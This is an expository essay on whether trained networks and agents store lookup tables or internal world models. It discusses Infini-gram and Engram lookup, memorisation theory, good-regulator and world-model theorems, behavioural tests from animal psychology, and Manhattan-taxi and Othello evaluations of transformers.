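A table that covers only what people have written can still predict surprisingly well. The classic version is the n-gram model, which counts how often each token has followed each short sequence of tokens. A 5-gram model looks at only the last four tokens, but Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Infini-gram* that its table for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. They instead stored the text itself, with a sorted index of every position in it. Their program finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in the collection and predicts whatever came next there. Their indexes covered 5 trillion tokens in total.

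The accuracy test used an index of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The figure rose above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long, but at least half of all matches were no longer than six tokens. Even with an index this large, the program can usually match only the last few tokens of a prompt, and it ignores everything before them. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

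The table also made up for some of the errors of Llama 2, a large language model with 70 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues combined the table's predictions with the model's, perplexity on test text fell from 4.65 to 4.20. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. In preliminary trials of open-ended writing, however, the table sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress.

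### A lookup table inside a language model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds lookup into the network itself. At each position, its Engram module looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. There are about $10^{15}$ possible groups of three, far too many for each to have its own row, so Engram uses hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any group of tokens into a row number. Unrelated groups sometimes share a row. To reduce the resulting errors, Engram looks up each group in eight tables with different formulas.

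The rows contain learned numbers that do not directly give the next token. The network compares the retrieved row with its current activations, which reflect the wider context, and multiplies the row by a number between 0 and 1. This number falls towards 0 if the row does not suit the context. The network then adds the result to its activations and continues computing.

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University measured how much of a model should consist of such tables. They started from a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. They then moved some of the idle parameters from experts into tables, keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. At both model sizes they tried, the best results came from putting 20–25% of the idle parameters in tables. In the larger model, which had 9.9 billion parameters,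 this reduced the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Moving too many parameters into tables made the models worse, and the researchers conclude that memory cannot replace computation in that range.

They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same text, one of them with 5.7 billion parameters in tables. Their scores included:

| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
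|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The largest of these gains was in reasoning, where a table of short phrases might seem least useful. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to ordinary networks using up their early layers reconstructing fixed expressions. In an example from earlier work, a network needed six layers to get from Wales the country to Diana, Princess of Wales. In the model with tables, activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without them, which leaves more layers for other work.

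With its tables switched off, the finished model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. These percentages are rough, because removing a part that the rest of the network has learned to rely on can do additional damage. They still indicate that the model relies largely on the tables for facts but much less for reading comprehension. Yet the model trained without tables scored almost as well on TriviaQA, so it must have stored most of the same facts in its ordinary weights.

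DeepSeek has since used the design on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for groups of two, three and four tokens. Each table has about 16 million rows. *NGM* (2026) lists several other recent designs, including one for a Qwen model that also combines hashed lookup with a check against the context.

### Small tables and rare cases

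The argument from size rules out a single complete table for open-ended input, but not a patchwork of small ones. For instance, the rule that guesses the kind of coin from its last three flips is a table of only 8 rows. If each such rule took 100 bits, a network with a billion parameters could hold 36 million of them.

Small tables can also be part of a general procedure. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, say that a huge lookup table feels like cheating because its code already contains all the results. They also describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by recalling single-digit products such as 7 × 8 and combining them. The child needs 100 memorised products, whereas a table of every three-digit number times every two-digit number would have 81,000. Tables combined in this way can share a mediator, as the adding machine's tables share the carry.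 The tables in a patchwork work separately, and each is reliable only for its own cases. An engineer can't determine which arrangement a network uses by counting its stored bits.

A system that performs well on new inputs can still be memorising. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a training example as memorised if the trained model is likely to label it correctly but would be unlikely to do so had that example been missing from training. He considers data made up of many groups, a few common and most rare, such as photographs of different bird species. A species that appears once in 50,000 training photographs might make up one in 50,000 future photographs, which would make its label worth remembering, or it might be so rare that it never appears again. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the labels of both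 kinds of species to avoid losing the useful ones.

Feldman proves that the cost of not doing so is at least

$$\text{excess error} \ge \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a group that appeared exactly once. As an example, he takes 50,000 groups in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In 50,000 samples from these groups, about 17% are the only one of their group. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

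The proof assumes that the learner cannot work out the labels of rare examples from the rest of the data. Some evidence that this happens in practice comes from private training, which limits how much any one example can influence a model. In an experiment that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later studies of images and language supported the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also benefit by combining memorised rare cases in new ways.

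Memorisation of this kind can also depend on internal variables. Two photographs of the same species almost never have identical pixels, so a table with a row for each exact photograph would not help with new ones. Feldman's result for such data therefore assumes that learning the label of one example also affects the predictions for others in its group. This is true of the nearest-neighbour method, which stores every example and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. Feldman notes that neural networks behave partly in this way, with similarity measured in their last internal layer. The label may then be a memorised entry that the network finds using a learned representation.

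## Proofs that planning requires a model, and what they leave open

In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth suggests that models rich in mediation should be instrumentally convergent, but he gives no argument for this. An argument can be reconstructed from the difference between storing facts and storing decisions, and several theorems formalize parts of it. Most of these theorems show that a capable agent's choices carry information about its environment, but not that the agent holds that information in a compact internal variable.

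### A map and a table of directions

An agent that has to get from any room to any other in a building of 100 rooms, each with four doors, could use either a map or a table. The map lists the room behind every door and has 400 entries. The table gives the best door for every combination of current room and destination and has 10,000 entries.

The difference is smaller in bits, because each map entry specifies one of 100 rooms, which takes 6.64 bits, while each table entry specifies one of four doors, which takes 2. The map needs about 2,660 bits and the table needs 20,000. The gap widens as the building grows, and for 10,000 rooms the map needs about 530,000 bits and the table needs 200 million.

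The map is also easier to correct. Suppose the building has two wings of 50 rooms, joined only by a front door and a back door. The table has 5,000 entries for journeys between the wings. If half of those journeys use the front door and it jams, up to 2,500 entries may be wrong. On the map, only two entries change, one for each side of the door.

If different doors jam on different days, a table needs separate directions for each case. The building has 200 doorways, since each one joins two rooms. A table covering every case in which exactly one door jams has 2 million entries. Covering every case in which exactly two jam takes 199 million, and covering every combination takes more than $10^{64}$. An agent with a map needs only 200 extra bits, one for each doorway to record whether its door is jammed.

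The instrumental-convergence argument generalises from cases like this. Different goals in the same environment depend on the same facts, such as where the doors lead. An agent that stores each fact once can work out what to do for any goal, even a new one, whereas an agent that stores decisions needs new entries for every goal. Storing facts takes less memory and experience, and makes it easier to adapt to changes. Training and natural selection should therefore favour storing facts, whatever the agent's goals are. The stored facts are also a mediator, because what the agent has seen of the building affects its later choices through them.

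This argument has a gap. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold across agents with different goals, but in the building a map is smaller than a table only if a single agent has many destinations. An agent that always goes to the same room needs a table of just 100 entries, or 200 bits, and the table remains smaller than the map for up to 13 destinations. One reply is that in a complicated world a single final goal breaks up into many smaller ones. For example, a robot that only delivers parcels still has to reach hundreds of addresses and find somewhere to charge. How far this is true depends on the goal and the environment, so counting entries can't settle it.

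The essay *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* focuses on the environment. It starts with an agent that stores good responses to as many situations as its memory allows, and handles a new situation by reusing the response stored for the most similar one. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the stored situations are close enough together. If the agent's memory is too small to store situations that densely, it is under pressure to estimate the actual state of the environment and compute a response. The essay places humans between lookup tables and ideal agents, since people plan but also rely on instincts and habits. Its author is more hesitant to conclude that the same pressure produces a search for ways to achieve goals.

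### What Conant and Ashby proved

A much older argument reaches a stronger conclusion, stated in the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator responds to a system's state $S$ with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator makes $Z$ as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy of $Z$.

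Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make $Z$ more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore mixes actions in a given state only if they lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby rule out this mixing too as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action is then a fixed function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model.

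In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth says that Conant and Ashby's may be "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. Their definition counts a regulator that merely copies the state as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can also count as one. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly. A reader of *A Generalization* objected that predictability does not determine which outcome the regulator should aim for, and that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything.

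Some of these problems are easy to fix. Suppose the regulator receives only a clue $X$ about the state, and must maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome on some scale. If two clues imply the same probabilities for the state, written $P(S \mid X)$, the regulator faces the same problem after either. An optimal regulator that doesn't vary its responses needlessly will respond to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had computed the probabilities and used only those to choose its response. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for entropy, and stresses that such theorems concern only inputs and outputs. The million-row coin table also behaves this way, because it gives the same forecast for all sequences with the same head count.

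### The Gooder Regulator theorem

To reach a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives $X$, stores something about it in a memory $M$, and then loses access to $X$. Later it receives a second piece of information, $Y$, which determines the task. It then chooses its action using only $M$ and $Y$. This result, known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, has four conditions:

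- The regulator makes optimal decisions, meaning that it maximises expected utility.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- Memory is costly, so $M$ contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- Many later tasks are possible. Whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for the state, at least one task has a different best action for each.

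Under these conditions, $M$ contains exactly the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$, in some encoding. Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that there is only one optimal strategy, where a strategy is a complete set of responses to the possible tasks. The proof then has four steps:

1. If two values of $X$ imply the same probabilities, they pose the same problem in every task, so the best strategy is the same for both.
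2. If they imply different probabilities, at least one task has a different best action for each, so the best strategies differ.
3. The regulator can use $X$ only through $M$, so $M$ must differ whenever the probabilities differ.
4. When the probabilities are the same, any difference in $M$ would use up memory without improving decisions, so $M$ must be the same.

Suppose $X$ is twenty flips of one of the mint's coins, and $Y$ is the price of a ticket that pays 100 points if the coin is heads-heavy. The regulator must buy or decline the ticket after losing access to the flips. If any price is possible, for any two head counts there is a price at which the regulator should buy with one count and decline with the other. $M$ must therefore distinguish all 21 counts. To save memory, $M$ must also treat all sequences with the same count alike.

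The variety of tasks determines how much detail $M$ needs. If the price is always 50 points, one bit recording whether more than ten flips were heads is enough. If the price can be any whole number from 1 to 99, five memory states are enough: eight heads or fewer, nine, ten, eleven, and twelve or more. Twelve heads make the ticket worth more than 99.98 points, which is above every possible price, so $M$ doesn't need to distinguish twelve heads from thirteen.

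This repairs the main weaknesses of the 1970 theorem. The regulator now stores a model of the system's probable states, and it can build that model from incomplete evidence. A regulator that always does the same thing would fail as soon as the tasks varied. But the newer theorem doesn't determine how the regulator gets from the flips to $M$, or from $M$ to a decision. The regulator could look up the head count in a million-row table, then use the count and the price to look up its decision in a second table.

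The conclusion doesn't follow without the penalty on memory, because $M$ could then be a complete copy of the flips and the regulator's decisions would be just as good. Similarly, a transformer that can attend to a whole conversation doesn't have to summarise the early part before it is clear what the user wants.

Wentworth also acknowledges that this account doesn't explain concepts such as "dog". The general properties of dogs include a shared genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which is too much for a person to remember and can't be worked out by looking at dogs. People still think of dogs as having general properties in common, though they don't know most of them. The Gooder Regulator theorem covers what to remember about $X$, but it doesn't explain why a model should include a variable whose value the agent doesn't know. Wentworth considers this an open research question.

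He offers a partial answer based on language. People can usually learn what "dog" means from one to five labelled examples, even though they have all seen different dogs, so they must already have noticed many of the same patterns. This suggests that words refer to things people can estimate from any typical sample, which is a form of redundancy. The argument for it doesn't depend on limited memory.

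### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result that makes no assumptions about how an agent works inside. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the term for a representation of the current state.

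The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state exactly, and its policy gives a definite action for each history and goal. Its goals can be sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or either-or choices between such sequences, where $n$ is the goal depth. Its regret is limited by a failure rate $\delta$, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

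In the proof, an experimenter recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door leads to the garden 70% of the time, and the agent has to try it 50 times. With its first action, the agent bets that it will reach the garden either more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times, and it succeeds if it is right. A perfect agent chooses "more" when $r$ is 34 or less and "at most" when $r$ is 35 or more, because 35 is the median number of times it reaches the garden. The experimenter can try every $r$ from 0 to 50, see that the choice switches at 35, and divide by 50 to get 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but $\delta$ limits how far off the switch can be.

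If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $q$ is the recovered estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|q-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 0.5, no regret and a goal depth of 51, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent has the same bound at depth 101. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001, even with no regret. The agent may also know little about rare events. If the transition probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives bets for which the error shrinks faster with depth, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

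Richens and colleagues conclude that agents don't need a world model if they only ever have to reach their goal with their next action. They prove that even a perfect policy for such an agent places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. For example, to get into the garden on one attempt, the agent needs to know which door is most likely to lead there, but not how likely it is.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on varying amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed low.

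The assumption that the agent is competent can't be dropped altogether. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet the performance bound in its real environment, the same behaviour would meet it under some other set of transition probabilities. An experimenter who wrongly assumed the agent was competent could then recover a false model that still explains its behaviour.

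### Hidden states, average performance and single goals

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the whole state. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the result to such environments by assuming that episodes can be restarted, so that an experimenter can recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) does not need restarts. It also allows agents to randomize their choices, and requires low regret only on average rather than for every goal.

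Nayebi's agents bet on whether an outcome will follow a given series of actions. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.9. An agent that always bets on it wins 90% of the time, while an agent that makes the wrong bet 10% of the time wins 82%, which is a regret of 0.089. In general, if the probability differs from one half by $m$ and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, its regret is

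$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent with low regret must therefore usually make the right bet, except when the odds are nearly even and mistakes cost little.

An agent with low regret cannot have the same memory after two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. For example, two histories of twenty coin flips might both end in heads, one with eleven heads in total and the other with nine. The next flip is heads with probability 0.890 after the first history and 0.110 after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it will win only half its bets on average across the two, compared with a best possible 89%, for a regret of 0.44. Low regret does not require the agent to remember differences that no bet tests.

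Even perfect bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that two agents' memories match, except for how they label the contents, if both agents approach zero regret on the same bets, the bets cover every relevant difference, and neither memory distinguishes between histories that call for the same decisions. Wentworth is looking for this kind of agreement between different minds, but Nayebi assumes the last condition, that the memories are minimal, and does not derive it from good performance.

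All these results concern agents that face many goals or bets. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study an agent with one goal, which is closer to what instrumental convergence requires. Their environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and at the start every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The agent's reward depends on the state and is not the same in every state. They prove that learning the optimal policy always provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. The amount is the same for any such reward and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

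The proof depends on symmetry. There are $m^n$ possible policies, and swapping what the actions do can turn an environment where one policy is best into one where any other policy is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and because ties almost never occur, that share is $1/m^n$. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to that fraction.

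With 100 states and four actions, this comes to 200 bits, the size of a table that lists one action for each state. A lookup table can therefore hold all of this information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues state that their result doesn't establish what form a world model takes. The result also doesn't show that agents with different rewards learn the same things, because each could learn a different 200 bits.

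### From information to form

A lookup table can also satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Suppose a clerk writes down the right answer to each of the 51 questions about the garden door. The list contains "more" 35 times and "at most" 16 times, so an experimenter could recover the probability of 0.7 from it. But 0.7 isn't on the list, and changing one answer would leave the other 50 unchanged. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

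A table covering every goal would be far too large, since even with 20 states and 5 actions, a single sub-goal can be any of $2^{100}$ sets of state-action pairs. But the proof requires competence on only a small selection of bets. According to Nayebi, the number of bets grows in proportion to the depth $n$, the number of actions, and the square of the number of states, which suggests about 100,000 bets at depth 50 in this environment. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with about 28,000 parameters could memorise the answers. Storing the 2,000 transition probabilities to similar precision would take only about 11,000 bits, so a system with limited memory would do better to store the probabilities.

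Nayebi's memory theorem has a similar loophole because it allows memory to be any function of the agent's history. An agent that stores its whole history never merges two histories, so it satisfies the theorem automatically. The Gooder Regulator theorem rules this out by penalizing memory use, and the convergence result does so by assuming minimality. Both results explain the presence of the information by good performance, but they need these extra assumptions to make it compact.

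*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the information can be present without an explicit model. Its experiments used model-free agents, which learn how good each action is for each goal instead of learning to predict what happens next. A method called P-learning extracted accurate transition models from these agents, even when they had trained on very few goals. In MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, agents trained on velocity goals yielded almost the same model as agents trained on other goals.

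This supports part of the instrumental-convergence argument, because agents with different goals acquired similar information about the environment. But the method computes the transition model outside the agent, so it doesn't show that the agent has an internal variable that an experimenter could change to affect its behaviour for every goal.

The strongest case for an internal variable comes from environments that vary. In the building with jammed doors, the agent might learn which doors are jammed before it learns its destination. No table can cover every combination of jammed doors, and the agent must remember which ones are jammed until it learns where to go, so two of the Gooder Regulator conditions hold without any special assumption. Even then, a patchwork may do well enough. A table of the best and second-best door for each journey has 20,000 entries and would get the agent around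 many jams, although the agent might sometimes go in circles. Wentworth's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, because the theorem assumes optimal decisions.

### Models as interpretations

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but they regard the model as partly the observer's rather than a property of the system alone. The observer decides which situations count as good, then identifies a set of good situations that the agent and its environment will never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with that internal state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

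Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one internal state, so the belief the observer attributes to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects also has a model, but the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues say that many systems of interest lie between these extremes. A system can have several valid interpretations, although the patterns in its behaviour that make them possible are real.

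Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of older theorems, which show that an agent whose choices are consistent acts as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. But some beliefs and preferences fit even an agent that acts completely at random, so a good fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. Their own theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which means the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones.

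The distinction between a latent variable and a table isn't arbitrary even on the interpretive view, because the two coin predictors respond differently when an experimenter overwrites a stored number, whatever beliefs an observer attributes to them.

### When stored answers are better

The argument for a map also leaves out the time it takes to use it. To find a route, an agent may have to check up to 400 doors, whereas a table gives the next door in one step. The agent can store, or cache, the route and reuse it whenever it makes the same journey from the same room, provided no doors have changed.

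Caching answers is particularly useful for a neural network because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before each output. Memory may be less of a constraint, since the complete 20,000-bit table would fit in about 5,600 parameters at the rate Morris and colleagues found. Richens and colleagues also accept that deliberate planning is not always necessary or even desirable, and that people often handle new tasks using quick heuristics.

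Whether caching is worthwhile depends on how often goals repeat and how often the environment changes. Suppose ten of the 100 rooms account for 90% of journeys. A table for those ten destinations has 1,000 entries and takes 2,000 bits, which is less than the map. An agent could use the table for those journeys and keep the map for the rest. The table would then be a bypass, and altering the map would affect only one journey in ten. If doors jammed often, the stored answers would soon be out of date, and the map would be more useful. But if the doors never changed and training included only the ten common destinations, the agent would not benefit from a map.

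## Tests that use only a system's behaviour

An agent that uses a map and an agent that uses a table of directions can take identical routes until a door is blocked. Psychologists had the same problem with animals, whose internal states they could not read or overwrite, so they developed ways to test for shared internal variables using only behaviour. Researchers have since applied similar tests to neural networks.

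### Thirst as an intervening variable

In 1959 the American psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to show when a latent variable is worth assuming. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can then measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water. There are nine links to describe if each cause acts on each effect separately, but only six if every cause acts on thirst and thirst acts on every effect. With ten causes and ten effects, the number falls from 100 to 20.

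Psychologists called thirst in this role an intervening variable, but they didn't agree on what the term meant. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) pointed out that Clark Hull, a leading theorist of learning, used "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as roughly equivalent terms. The difference matters because a variable can simplify an observer's diagram without corresponding to anything in the rat.

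But a single variable makes a testable prediction. Suppose twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt make rats press a bar at the same rate. If both act only through thirst, and thirstier rats always press faster, then the two groups are equally thirsty. They should also drink the same amount and tolerate the same amount of quinine. With nine separate links, a match on one measure gives no reason to expect a match on the others.

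*When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (Whiten, 2011; first published in 1996) applies the idea to apes. An ape might have a separate rule for each combination of cue and response, such as avoiding food when a rival is facing it. Or it might use many cues to judge whether the rival knows about the food, and use that one judgement to guide many responses. Whiten considers the second ape to be reading minds, because it treats the rival's mental state as an intervening variable.

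### Outputs that vary together

Elliott Sober's *Black box inference* (1998) proposes a test of a model with an intervening variable against a model without one. The test is whether outputs vary together even when the input stays the same.

Suppose the input is identical on every trial, but noise sets an internal state to 0 or 1 with equal chance. If two outputs each independently match that state 90% of the time, they agree with each other on 82% of trials. If each output instead has its own route from the input, with its own independent noise, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two agree on only 50% of trials. Twenty trials are often enough to tell the difference, because a shared state gives about 16 agreements on average, and independent routes would give 16 or more only 0.6% of the time.

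The experimenter has to hold the input fixed because two separate routes could otherwise produce agreement by responding to the same changes in the input. Agreement also falls quickly towards chance as the outputs get noisier. If each output matches the state with probability $q$, the two outputs agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is only 52% when $q$ is 0.6. That excess over 50% would take about 2,500 trials to reach two standard errors.

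A deterministic system gives no correlations to measure, because its internal state and outputs never vary when the input is fixed. The counting predictor makes the same forecasts every time it receives the same twenty flips, and so would two unrelated tables. Language models are a mixed case, because the randomness usually enters after the network has computed the probabilities, when a program uses them to pick each word. If someone asks two questions in separate conversations, the picks are independent, and the answers may be uncorrelated even if both depend on one internal variable. If someone asks both in one conversation, the second answer can depend directly on the first, which is now part of the input.

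A lookup table with shared randomness can also produce correlated outputs. Suppose it has 100 rows for the same input, each holding a pair of outputs. In 41 rows both outputs are 0, in 41 both are 1, and in 18 they differ. If the system picks a row at random and reads both outputs from it, they agree 82% of the time. The row number is a common cause of the two outputs, but it carries no information about the world. Correlation between outputs for the same input therefore shows that they share a source of variation, which need not be a useful latent variable.

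### What chimpanzees know about their rivals

Sober used his procedure to examine whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant one could see and went for food hidden from it. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that chimpanzees could be relying on regularities in behaviour, and that nothing is gained by assuming they also think about mental states.

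Chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor overwhelmingly prefer an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes Sober's proposal to give each animal both tasks in quick succession. If the choices depend on separate rules about sight and sound, success at one task should not predict success at the other when the stimuli are held fixed. If both choices depend on a belief about whether the competitor will notice, successes should tend to occur together.

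Andrews objects that a chimpanzee could connect the two tasks without any concept of a mind. It might have learned that it gets food when rivals don't detect it, and detection doesn't require a mind, since even litmus paper can detect things. This objection matters less for whether chimpanzees use a latent variable than for whether they have a concept of a mind, because "detection" would also be a single variable linking many cues to many responses. Andrews notes that on Whiten's weaker standard, evidence of either variable would be enough. A more serious problem is that differences in alertness could explain the correlation, because alert chimpanzees may do better than tired ones at both tasks.

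*Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also finds that Sober's approach doesn't answer the sceptics, but it applies the same statistical reasoning to the models that chimpanzees themselves might use. It concludes that a mind-reading model would give a chimpanzee an adaptive advantage, which is a reason to expect such latent variables to evolve, but not a way to detect them.

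### Changing one fact

Revaluation tests work on deterministic systems too. The experimenter changes one fact, lets the system learn about the change in one setting, and checks whether the system adjusts every behaviour that depends on that fact.

In an animal version, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets and later, away from the lever, becomes ill after eating them. The experimenter then returns it to the lever but delivers no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about them there. The rat should press less from the start if it represents what the lever delivers, but as much as before if it has only stored the response of pressing.

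In the building of 100 rooms, the experimenter could show the agent that the front door between the wings has jammed, then send it on journeys it has not made since. If the agent uses a map, it should change every route that relied on that door and keep the rest. Checking that the other routes stay the same rules out an agent that changed all its routes indiscriminately. If the agent uses a table of directions, it should keep walking to the jammed door on each journey that relied on it, until experience corrects the entry for that journey.

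Failing this test does not show that the agent lacks a map, because it may use stored routes for its most common journeys.

### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether a network treats histories alike when they lead to the same state. A "world model" here is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that in the smallest such model of a world, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. Histories can therefore be grouped by their legal continuations, much as coin sequences can be grouped by their forecasts.

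A model can score well on a test of whether its next moves are legal without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because few columns are full until near the end of the game.

Their main experiment used taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. To test each model, they took two partial routes that led to the same intersection and had the same final destination, and sampled 30 continuations from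 the model after the first route. The model passed only if it gave every move in all 30 a probability above 1% after the second route as well.

They also tested the model on detours, in which a program replaced some of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random. This is close to a revaluation test, because one forced turn changes the taxi's position and every later turn should depend on the new position.

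| Training routes | Same-state score | Valid rides without detours | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the model trained on random walks was far from recovering the street map. The map they drew to best fit that model's rides contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

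The same-state score is strict, though, because a pair fails if even one of its 30 continuations is bad. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of the pairs would fail. A model could therefore score 0.50 even if it treats the two routes alike almost all the time.

The type of training data also made a large difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on the same-state test, and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the first model produced valid games 5% of the time and the second 97%. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved every fully specified seating puzzle it received, but scored 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

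### Replications and a second look at the taxi model

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. A standard transformer scored 0.65 on the same-state test and completed 85% of rides with 75% detours. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and 95%. The two measures do not always rank models in the same order. A third training method scored only 0.32 on the same-state test, but 87% of its rides with detours were valid.

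Results also vary with the training routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several moves ahead improved the same-state score on shortest routes. Teoh and colleagues found no improvement on random walks, where the score was 0.64 with this method and 0.65 without it.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the 2024 conclusion most directly in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internals of the original model trained on random walks and found an accurate representation of the intersections and streets. They traced the model's errors to occasional confusion about where the taxi was on this map. In 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test, including 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations after both routes.

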